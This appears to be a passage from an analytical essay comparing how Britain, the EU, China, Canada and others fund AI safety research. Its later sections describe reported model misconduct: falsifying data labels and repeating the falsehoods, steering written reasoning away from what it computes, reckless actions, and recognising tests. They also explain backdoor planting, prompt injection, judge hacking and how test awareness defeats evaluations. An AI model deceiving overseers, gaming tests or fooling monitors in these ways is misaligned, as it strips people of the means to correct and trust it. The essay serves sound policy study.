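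OpenAI pays for a fifth of the fund and might want a say in what it supports. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's statement that its money doesn't influence how AISI selects projects. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant.

### What the money buys

AISI describes three of the 60 projects in some detail, and says it picked them to show the range.

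LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Another component tracks where information came from and how far to trust it. If this works, the research agent could propose a proof and the checker could explain in plain English that step 40 doesn't follow from step 39.

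This is scalable oversight, so it belongs with superhuman alignment. It has an obvious weakness, which is that a checker's explanation in English might not be the real reason for its verdict. (Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, though expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.)

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI alignment. Economists can design an auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, and the same approach might produce rules under which an AI system does best by behaving well. The group also studies what an AI system should remember. Unlike a human accountant, an AI agent could be made to forget past audits, which might stop it from learning how to get past the auditors. This work is relevant to both near-term reliability and superhuman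 alignment, because companies could use such rules on today's agents and would need them more as agents improve.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make the results of training more predictable. Training is a search for settings that give a model few errors, but many different settings may score equally well, and nobody can predict whether the result will be a model with the intended goal or a different one. The group's search method is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If a developer knew that the method would find the intended goal 70 percent of the time, they could look for changes that raised the odds to 95 percent. This is shared work too, because the group will also test whether its method speeds up training and improves performance, which may give companies a reason to want it apart from alignment.

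That makes one project on superhuman alignment, two on shared work and none on near-term reliability. Three projects chosen by the funder are a poor sample of 60. The scope of the call is better evidence, because AISI asked only for work on risks from misaligned systems. A proposal to help drones see through fog wouldn't have qualified. If a third of the money went to superhuman alignment, it would get £9 million, or about $12 million. An even split of AI Forge's $40 million would give superhuman alignment at most $8.9 million. So the Alignment Project leans more towards superhuman alignment than AI Forge does.

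### What AISI thinks alignment has to solve

The AI Security Institute (AISI) works on alignment partly because it expects AI control to stop working. Its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes control methods in which AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people investigate it. AISI thinks that past some level of AI capability, these investigations will become too hard for people.

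Britain wants alignment methods that together solve three problems. One is scalable oversight, which AISI presents as the question of how to reward the right behaviour during training when you can't judge it.

Another concern is that mistakes might not be random. Suppose training guarantees that the research agent gets at most one proof in 1,000 wrong. If it writes 10,000 proofs, up to ten will be wrong. Ten mistakes scattered across mathematics would do little harm, but they could be disastrous if they were all in the proofs that a government relied on to decide whether the next AI system was safe. AISI wants interpretability research that can rule out mistakes being concentrated where they would do the most harm.

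The remaining problem is getting an AI assistant to do its best. People will need AI help to supervise AI, and an assistant that could find a flaw in a proof won't help if it doesn't look hard enough.

Irving has spent years on an approach to oversight called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that lying is harder, because the liar has to defend a false claim and the opponent can point to it. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that while he was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with people, who debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways to cheat, then got stuck on one.

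A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater would say there must be a mistake but couldn't say where. Irving says nobody has a good solution. He also says that current models can't sustain a debate beyond a couple of rounds, so tests on them don't show what would happen with superhuman ones.

### ARIA's mathematical guarantees

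ARIA has put more than twice as much money, £59 million, into a single programme, Safeguarded AI, which started in mid-2024 and ends in 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees. In his design, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system's output meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

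Suppose an AI system controls a large battery on the electricity grid. Let x be how many degrees hotter the battery is than the air around it. According to the world model, the battery loses a tenth of that extra heat every minute, and nothing the AI does can add more than 4 degrees. A minute later, the new value x′ must satisfy:

x′ ≤ 0.9x + 4

The specification requires x to stay below 60. If x is 40 or less, then x′ is at most 0.9 × 40 + 4, which is 40. A battery that starts at 40 or below therefore stays there, whatever the AI does. The verifier can check this without any information about how the AI works. Real systems need much longer proofs, which are hard to find but much easier to check, so ARIA wants AI to find them.

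The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If dust clogs the fan and the battery loses only a twentieth of its extra heat each minute, x can rise from 40 to above 60 within 14 minutes. The proof would still be correct for the modelled battery, but it wouldn't apply to the real one. The specification is also a problem, because "do honest research" is very hard to specify, even though a specification for a battery is easy to write.

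ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in jobs such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. The programme also aimed to persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. This was shared work, and it could reasonably be called superhuman alignment because it could have let people rely on systems whose work they couldn't judge. But a gatekeeper doesn't change what a system is trying to do, so it is closer to AI control.

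ARIA dropped its plan to give £18 million to a nonprofit to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies were improving their models so fast that they would soon provide the abilities he had wanted to pay for. He told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed to stop during a call.

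ARIA moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped the next round of funding for projects like the battery, and Dalrymple became an adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 revised plan by his successor, Nora Ammann, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become unlikely to come in time. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is looking for teams to build software with proven security properties in eight-week sprints, while another team tries to break it. The plan includes scalable oversight, but as one of six aims within one part of the tools work.

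Among its results, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* highlights a project on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now testing its ideas with companies. This is sensible near-term reliability work, but ARIA is still building the general toolkit.

Compared with its own plan from 2024, Safeguarded AI has tilted towards near-term reliability. Its tools are still shared work, and secure software would also make it harder for a misaligned agent to break out of a sealed environment. Dalrymple says that if AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to make an impact sooner, and information technology gives quick feedback. Military need doesn't seem to be the reason. In a simple model of national self-interest, a nearer danger makes alignment research more valuable, but at ARIA it pushed the programme towards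 work that could be finished.

### Testing, smaller grants and a new name

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is best known for testing models. Recent work featured on its front page measures how far freely downloadable models trail the leading ones at cyberattacks, and how well chatbots persuade people. Like CAISI's tests, these studies count as near-term reliability work unless they look for hidden behaviour.

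The AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, *Strengthening AI Resilience*, did not address superhuman systems either. It lists 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Judging by their titles, three are about how AI agents cooperate or compete and one is about how AI should make hard choices. Those four could count as shared work. The others cover topics such as AI in hospitals, training for union members, disinformation during emergencies and gadgets that spy on people. Some of that is near-term reliability, but much of it is about how society copes with AI, which doesn't quite fit any of the three classes.

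| Programme | Money | Source | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | 16 backers, three of them British public bodies | Superhuman alignment and shared work |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | British public money | Shared work, moving towards near-term reliability |
| Systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | British public money | Near-term reliability, some shared work and some outside the classes |
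| AISI's October 2026 allocation | £120 million | British public money | Near-term reliability for testing and standards, unclear for research |

The last row comes from a package the government announced on 24 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the £120 million is for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. If a quarter of it went to alignment grants, those grants would be worth more than the whole Alignment Project, but there is no public breakdown.

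AISI changed its name from Safety to Security on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI*. The order of events doesn't suggest that the change led it to drop research on distant dangers. The systemic grants date from the Seoul AI summit in 2024, before the change. A month after the change, AISI opened a fund for security problems such as cyberattacks and misuse, with up to £200,000 per project, as its *Grants* page describes. The Alignment Project followed four months later.

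AISI made its biggest commitment to superhuman alignment under its new name. The name may have helped, because AISI could present a misaligned system as a threat to "our collective security" and ask for money on the same grounds as for stopping hackers. But it is too early to rule out that the name will gradually shift funding away from alignment. The October package puts AISI's money next to £130 million for cybersecurity and £165 million for protection against biological threats, and a minister could easily decide that a security institute should focus on those areas.

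### Why would Britain do this?

Ministers say alignment is good for Britain. When the fund launched, technology secretary Peter Kyle said it would help protect the British public from the most serious risks of AI. By February 2026 the government was talking more about trust. In its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption, and the government links alignment to faster medical scans and new jobs.

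The argument about trust doesn't fit the research very well. Patients want the software that reads their scans to be right, and work on near-term reliability would help with that much sooner than a checker for superhuman science. Protection from catastrophe fits the research better. A government that just wanted the problem solved would pay the best researchers wherever they lived, and North American teams lead all three projects that AISI describes. If the government had wanted a benefit that only Britain would enjoy, it would probably have spent more of the money in Britain.

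But if protection were the main motive, spending should rise as AI systems become more capable. Instead, the next round of grants never opened. The government had promised it for the summer of 2026, and in March UK AISI still expected to take applications then. By August it said on its website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The £120 million could make up for this later.

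Perhaps Britain wanted influence. It can't outspend America on AI, but £15 million was enough to make it one of the world's largest funders of alignment research. A middle power specialising to gain influence would want its fund to be noticed and would welcome contributions from others. That matches what happened. The deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced the grants as an international AI summit in India ended, and the government used the occasion to call Britain "uniquely positioned to lead global efforts" on trustworthy AI.

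Relying on foreign companies' money also has a drawback. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that Britain shouldn't let foreign technology giants have undue influence over its data and infrastructure.

The desire for influence explains why Britain publicised its funding better than it explains why Britain chose alignment. Britain could have sought influence by specialising in testing, where AISI already had a reputation and privileged access to the leading models. But even a government that cared mainly about its standing would have had a good reason to hold the second round after announcing it publicly.

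The people who worked at AISI and ARIA help explain the choice of subject. Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining AISI, and in its agenda AISI lists debate first among the methods it hopes to improve. Dalrymple had spent five years developing the idea behind Safeguarded AI. If a few people set the agenda, it should follow their interests and change when they leave or change their minds. A few conversations led ARIA to cancel an £18 million plan. AISI's own grants also differed according to who ran them. The systemic grants, which two research funding bodies helped to run, included nothing on superhuman alignment, whereas AISI's Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project.

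In 2026 Irving and other members of that team left and, with researchers from a group called Timaeus, started Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superhuman AI. The second round failed to open the same year. AISI hasn't connected the two events, and it may well still have people working on alignment. But a fund that depends on a handful of specialists would be hard to run again after several of them had left.

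The influence of a few researchers can't be the whole explanation, because they can't spend public money without ministers' approval. Ministers probably wanted a project on AI safety that Britain could lead, and researchers who cared about superhuman alignment then chose what it would be. If so, national interest allowed this research but didn't require it. DARPA's managers also have plenty of freedom, but none has started a similar programme, so whom a government hires seems to matter a great deal.

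Irving's group, Resolution, has since found a much richer backer. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports support from the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring and the group's computing needs, but even the other $108 million is about three times the value of the Alignment Project. The grant is good news for Britain if it mainly wanted the world to do more alignment research, but less so if it wanted influence, because Resolution's main office will be in Berkeley, California.

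## What do the European Union, China, Canada and Asian governments pay for?

Britain explicitly asked for alignment research and got more than 800 applications, but few other governments have made a similar request. Most other governments fund AI safety for different reasons, and the European Union's main reason is that it has a law to enforce.

### The European Union needs evidence

The European Commission set up its AI Office to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission says the office's job is to protect people's health, safety and rights while giving businesses legal certainty. The office can evaluate general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. If a model looks too dangerous, the Commission can ask its developer to reduce the risk or restrict access.

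In 2025 the office sought contractors to help with this through a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong post written to encourage safety groups to bid, lists €2 million for cyberattacks, €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million for harmful manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million for the fifth risk lot, on "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth lot.

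Loss of control here includes AI systems that become deceptive or hard to align with human values, so the EU is paying for some form of work on deceptive alignment. But it isn't paying anyone to align a system. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* lists much the same tasks for the contractors on each of the five lots covering specific risks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to model the risk, help set thresholds for it, and build tests that only the Commission can see.

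The loss-of-control lot counts as shared work because deception will probably get worse as models improve. The other lots count as near-term reliability, as do most of the tests that CAISI and AISI run on current models. By this classification, about 80 percent of the money goes to near-term reliability, 20 percent to shared work and none to superhuman alignment.

A regulator might stop at testing because it can leave the fixes to the company. Suppose the AI Office decides that a model may try to switch off its own monitoring at most once in 1,000 runs. Testers need about 3,000 runs without a single attempt to be 95 percent sure that a model meets the limit. If they see ten attempts instead, the Commission can demand a fix without knowing how to make one.

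So a regulator's need for evidence produces a tilt too, at least compared with the Alignment Project, but it works differently from an army's need for dependable tools. An army pays to make drones work in fog because it owns the drones. A regulator doesn't own the models, and it needs results that will hold up when a company disputes them. It also has more reason than the army to care about deception, since a model that hides its behaviour during tests makes the regulator's evidence worthless. (Keeping the tests private stops companies from training models to pass them, but it doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is in a test.)

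A regulator may also do more for alignment than its spending suggests. If a company can't sell its model in Europe until it fixes the model's behaviour, it might spend far more on alignment than the €1.8 million the Commission spent on finding the problem. But this works only while testers can recognise a failure. If nobody can follow the research agent's proofs, nobody can count the mistakes in them, and a regulator that wanted to set a threshold for such mistakes would need scalable oversight, which none of the tender's lots covers.

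A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, won the weapons lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will deliver threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. One partner, SecureBio, studies biological threats. SecureBio (2026) describes the work as its second major government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI in the United States. A European regulator and an American agency with a national security mission have bought much the same thing from the same supplier. Both use the results to judge models that companies have already built, and that shared use seems to matter more than why each agency wants the results.

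The EU's other spending in this area also goes mostly to testing. The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* has a budget of €1.5 million. At the AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The figures above describe what the EU buys as a regulator, not its research budget. The Digital Europe Programme funds the tender, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports, whereas most European research grants come from a much bigger programme, Horizon Europe. The EU's portfolio as a science funder could look quite different.

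### China mostly pays for something else

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is one of the main state funders of basic research. Its 2026 budget for science grants is 41.86 billion yuan, or about $6.15 billion (CGTN, 2026). It runs a programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI. Most of the research the programme asks for has little to do with robustness or explainability, although the NSFC lists weaknesses in both among the problems it wants to solve, and the programme's title suggests a focus on near-term reliability.

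In its call for proposals, *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), NSFC planned to fund about 15 small projects at 400,000 yuan each, six larger ones at 3 million and three at 8 to 12 million. The total is 48 to 60 million yuan, or roughly $7 million to $8 million, over three or four years. These are planned amounts, not awards.

The call has 17 research directions, and none is about alignment, scalable oversight or deception. At least seven apply AI to other fields, such as rare diseases, virtual cells and new metals. Others are about making models more capable or efficient, such as an operating system that should improve performance by at least half. None of these projects fits any of the three classes of AI safety research.

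A few research directions do bear on safety. One covers the theory of deep learning, including "grokking", in which a model that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule after much more training. Understanding grokking could help researchers predict when a model will pick up a new ability or goal, so this work arguably serves both near-term reliability and superhuman alignment. Another direction, explainable AI for chemical reactions, is near-term reliability work.

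Another direction combines logic with deep learning to prove theorems automatically. It is shared work for the same reason that ARIA's proof-checking tools are. It could find gaps in the research agent's proofs, but it wouldn't help much with the agent's other work, because claims such as "this experiment is a good idea" can't be proved mathematically.

The NSFC's programme also shows why titles are an unreliable way to classify grants. The guide's English translator notes that one Chinese word can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", and chose the first. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) calls the same programme "Interpretable and Generalizable". Someone sorting grants by title would put the programme under near-term reliability in one translation and shared work in the other.

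The 2026 call is about half the size, at 22 to 30 million yuan. Its 11 directions include fusion reactor design, aircraft engines and quantum physics, and only one, on the theory of how neural networks work, looks much like shared work. Medicine, biology, physics and materials were already prominent in the NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023), so this isn't a recent drift away from safety.

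The NSFC appeals openly to national interest, saying the programme should support China's "dominant" position in international competition over science and technology. But that motive has directed money towards scientific discoveries, as the Genesis Mission did in America, rather than towards either reliability or superhuman alignment.

Local governments fund AI research too. NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025) summarises a joint call from Shanghai's science commission and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab for work on "Large Models for Artificial General Intelligence". The call has nine technical directions and funds up to two projects in each at 500,000 yuan per project, for a maximum of 9 million yuan (about $1.25 million) in the first phase. One direction is on tracing where a model's statements come from and another is on identifying AI-generated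 content, both of which are near-term reliability work. Two others are meant to help models evolve by themselves and AI agents carry out long tasks with more autonomy, but the call, unlike the Alignment Project, does not fund research on oversight.

### Is Chinese alignment money hidden elsewhere?

China may still fund more alignment research than these calls suggest. The most promising candidate is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment ("superalignment" usually means aligning systems smarter than people). Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the lab, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. The lab belongs with superhuman alignment if its projects match its name, but as with DARPA, the name alone doesn't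 show that they do.

Concordia AI, a Beijing group that tracks AI safety in China, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia identified 28 main research groups, 20 of them at universities, where the state presumably pays most researchers' salaries. So the government probably supports a good deal of safety research through general university funding, without ever having issued a call for it.

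China has also offered some dedicated safety grants. Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, but also mentioned a new grant programme on the safety and evaluation of generative AI. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #7* lists "government funding for safety and alignment research" among its headlines. The headline shows that alignment grants exist, but "alignment" could mean anything from stopping a chatbot's insults to supervising superhuman science, so we can't tell from it whether the grants fund near-term reliability or superhuman alignment.

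The biggest gap in the public record may be China's national programme on next-generation AI. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"*, applicants must log in or ask their university to see the full 2026 guide. The guide could contain a large alignment programme or none.

Outsiders' accounts of the state's safety institutions aren't encouraging, though. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino argues that none of the largest ones works mainly on safety. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with a safety programme and contributions to about a tenth of the papers that Concordia counts, but it also builds its own models. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere, started in February 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs at other institutions, without a budget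 or staff of its own. The safety tests that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, runs on companies' models are near-term reliability work. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the latest round.

Chinese officials know about the problem, despite the lack of visible funding. Since 2024, the official AI safety framework has included the possibility that AI will copy itself and seek power, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That reasoning matches the short time horizon in the simple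 model of national self-interest.

### Canada joins someone else's fund

Canada's AI Safety Institute, whose initials are also CAISI, has a small but broad C$27 million research programme at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. According to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the programme would start with known and emerging risks, not the longer-term danger that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Canada openly chose near-term work over superhuman alignment, and its armed forces had no obvious part in that choice.

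The first ten projects each got C$100,000 for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes several of them. Two address near-term reliability, one by building a tool to detect foreign interference and the other by trying to stop models from memorising private information. Yoshua Bengio leads a project on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. This work serves both near-term reliability and superhuman alignment, since a deceptive model would hide its real reasons. Another project is on aligning AI with human values.

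CIFAR has also set up two larger networks, on fake evidence in courts and on linguistic inequality. In 2026 it added eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, worth more than C$1 million in total (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Much of this work, like Britain's systemic safety grants, is about how society copes with AI and doesn't fit the three classes. Canada's National Research Council runs a separate stream of research on priorities such as cybersecurity, according to Granted AI.

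Canada funds superhuman alignment through Britain's Alignment Project, to which it pledged C$1 million. CIFAR (2026) announced four projects under that scheme, using ideas from game theory, statistics and physics. Each gets C$165,000 for a year, plus computing power, and may get a second year. The four grants total C$660,000. According to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. Adding the social science projects and the alignment grants brings the total to roughly C$4.1 million by March 2026, of which the alignment grants make up about 16 percent. Some of the four projects are probably shared work, so 16 percent is an upper limit for superhuman alignment. It is still a larger share than superhuman alignment would get from AI Forge if funding were split evenly across either of its lists.

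Canada helped pay for Britain's AI safety research even though it could have used the results for free. According to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, the government wanted both responsible development and rapid, widespread adoption of AI. That sounds more like a reason to fund reliable software than superhuman alignment, but I suspect the low cost of joining mattered more.

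Britain had already written the call for proposals and found the reviewers, so Canada could have an alignment programme by paying about 2 percent of the fund's cost. Cornes and Sandler showed that one buyer's spending can encourage another's, and their result allows for cases like this.

### Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Australia's AI safety institute also backs the Alignment Project, which puts some Australian money into superhuman alignment and shared work. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have AI safety institutes too, but an institute can test models and write guidance without awarding grants. Singapore also hosted the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus, which lists priorities for safety research but doesn't show what governments fund. We can't tell whether these three countries' funding tilts toward near-term reliability until someone classifies their awards.

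### Does anything predict the tilt?

| Government | Main stated motive | Type of funder | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, defence and intelligence | Military advantage | Defence and intelligence agencies | Mostly near-term reliability; AI Forge adds shared work and one superhuman alignment challenge |
| United States, NSF | Safe AI systems | Civilian science funder | Near-term reliability in the five known grants |
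| Britain | Protection, trust and probably influence | AI security institute and research agencies | Superhuman alignment and shared work, with some near-term reliability |
| European Union, AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act | Regulator | About 80 percent near-term reliability and 20 percent shared work |
| China | Lead in science and technology | Civilian science funder | Mostly outside the classes, with some near-term reliability and shared work |
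| Canada | Responsible development and adoption | Research institute with public money | Mixed, with at most 16 percent superhuman alignment |
| Australia | Unclear | AI safety institute | Superhuman alignment and shared work, through Britain's fund |

The June list from AI Forge, which DARPA runs, included one challenge on superhuman alignment out of 15, or about 7 percent. The EU's tender and the NSFC's calls include nothing on it. Superhuman alignment can therefore be neglected without defence funding, though the older American programmes suggest that defence funding may make the neglect worse.

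Commercial aims don't explain which countries fund alignment either. Britain and Canada both talk about AI adoption and still fund alignment research, while China wants to lead in technology and has no visible funding call for it. Regulation looks like a better predictor because the EU funds work closely tied to its enforcement powers, but the EU is the only regulator in the table.

Of Canada and China, only Canada has publicly visible alignment grants, although the simple model predicts that China would be keener to pay. In that model, a bigger country gets more of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe. China has about 34 times as many people as Canada, so if both governments put the same value on a life, China should value the same alignment project about 34 times as highly. Secrecy or doubt about the danger could explain the mismatch.

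The comparison covers only six governments, and they aren't independent cases. Canada's and Australia's known funding for superhuman alignment goes through a fund that a small team in London designed. If Britain had never hired that team, DARPA's might be the only superhuman alignment entry in the table.

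## Does reliability research also help with superhuman systems?

Outside Britain, government funding for AI safety research has mostly gone to near-term reliability and shared work. That would matter much less if the same research also made superhuman systems safe. Some of it partly does, but it usually stops helping when somebody has to know the right answer.

### Planted backdoors and deceptive models

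IARPA's TrojAI looks for hidden behaviour that an enemy has planted in a model. A deceptively aligned model would also have hidden behaviour, though nobody planted it, so a good method for finding backdoors might detect that behaviour too.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried a similar search on ordinary computer programs. One AI model, called Houdini, adds a subtle backdoor to a working Python program. The altered program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong answer to one input that Houdini picks. Another model, the Guard, then inspects the code for anything suspicious.

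Even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their games against the weakest Guards. Smarter Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden. This is encouraging, but the backdoors were simple and people could often spot them easily.

Researchers who plant backdoors in models choose a specific trigger for each, such as a yellow square on a tank, so they can count how many backdoors a detector finds. The trigger for a deceptively aligned model might be its own conclusion that nobody is watching. It could reach that conclusion from thousands of different clues, so nobody could count the cases a detector missed.

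Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception that no one had planted in it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo gave the model a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human. Apollo could catch this because it knew the true labels.

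Researchers can still use planted backdoors to rule out bad detectors, because a detector that misses a planted backdoor probably won't find deception that arose on its own. But a detector that finds every planted backdoor may miss such deception too.

### What a model writes and what it computes

The participants in DARPA's Explainable AI programme read explanations of a classifier's decisions. Today's language models themselves write something like an explanation before they answer, a passage of reasoning called a chain of thought. An operator might hope to supervise a very capable model by reading its chain of thought.

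OpenAI tests whether this reasoning reveals what really affected an answer. Testers make a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether the change made a difference. On one set of health questions, the change did shift Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. (Its final answers were franker, and acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did.)

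OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when asked, for instance by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the history question it had been given. In its reasoning, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then it answered the question correctly.

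Anyone supervising Astra by reading its written reasoning would have learned about the mug. If this trend continues, the explanations models write for their operators will become less trustworthy as models improve, so research on making those explanations clearer won't carry over well to superhuman systems.

Interpretability carries over better because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability work indicates the model is aware at the time that it is doing something it shouldn't. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that a similar analysis suggested an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of the records examined.

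Nobody has a set of known correct answers for what a model is thinking, though. Researchers can test an interpretation of its internals by changing the relevant internal signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes, which gives decent evidence. But they still have to guess which signals to look for, and a system that thinks in ways people don't may have goals nobody thought to search for.

### Robustness to attack

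OpenAI trains its models against an AI attacker that tries to mislead them. One of the attacker's methods is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with Astra. If attacks succeed independently of one another, the chance of resisting 100 in a row rose from 2 to 81 percent. Astra's chance of resisting 1,000 in a row is still only 12 percent.

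Astra also improved against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training and that differed a lot from the ones included. So the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of known tricks.

Superhuman alignment will need this kind of robustness. If an AI judge supervises the research agent whose proofs nobody can follow, the agent may learn which arguments fool the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues call this "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). A judge that is hard to fool is useful against both foreign hackers and the system it supervises.

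But robustness training requires someone to determine whether each attack worked. That is easy when the attack is a hidden instruction for an agent to send money, because they can check whether the agent sent it, but much harder when the attack is a misleading proof. A model could also learn never to obey strangers and still have the wrong goal.

### Testing

The European Commission, CAISI and AISI all rely heavily on tests. If a model fails in a share p of its tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is:

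(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure is just under 5 percent. The EU's testers would therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests.

This works only if the tests resemble real use. A drone doesn't know whether the fog is part of an exercise, but a model with evaluation awareness may behave well because it has noticed the test. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks it isn't in a test, and that it recognises a share q of the tests but never mistakes real use for one. The upper limit on its failure rate in real use is then:

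3 / (n × (1 − q))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on failures in real use after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No limit |

More tests help if the model fails to recognise some of them and the tester knows roughly what share it recognises. If it recognises 90 percent, for example, 30,000 clean runs would bring the limit back to 0.1 percent. But testers usually don't know that share, and if the model recognises every test, a billion clean runs would reveal nothing about how it behaves in real use.

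Apollo had a similar case. It also gave Astra 20,000 runs of the labelling task with instructions explaining the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. By the rule of thumb, its failure rate on that task is below 0.015 percent. Yet across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, and in 50.6 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned.

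### How often do models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The team, which included two AISI researchers, collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and the rest from real use. They then asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark or from someone with a real need.

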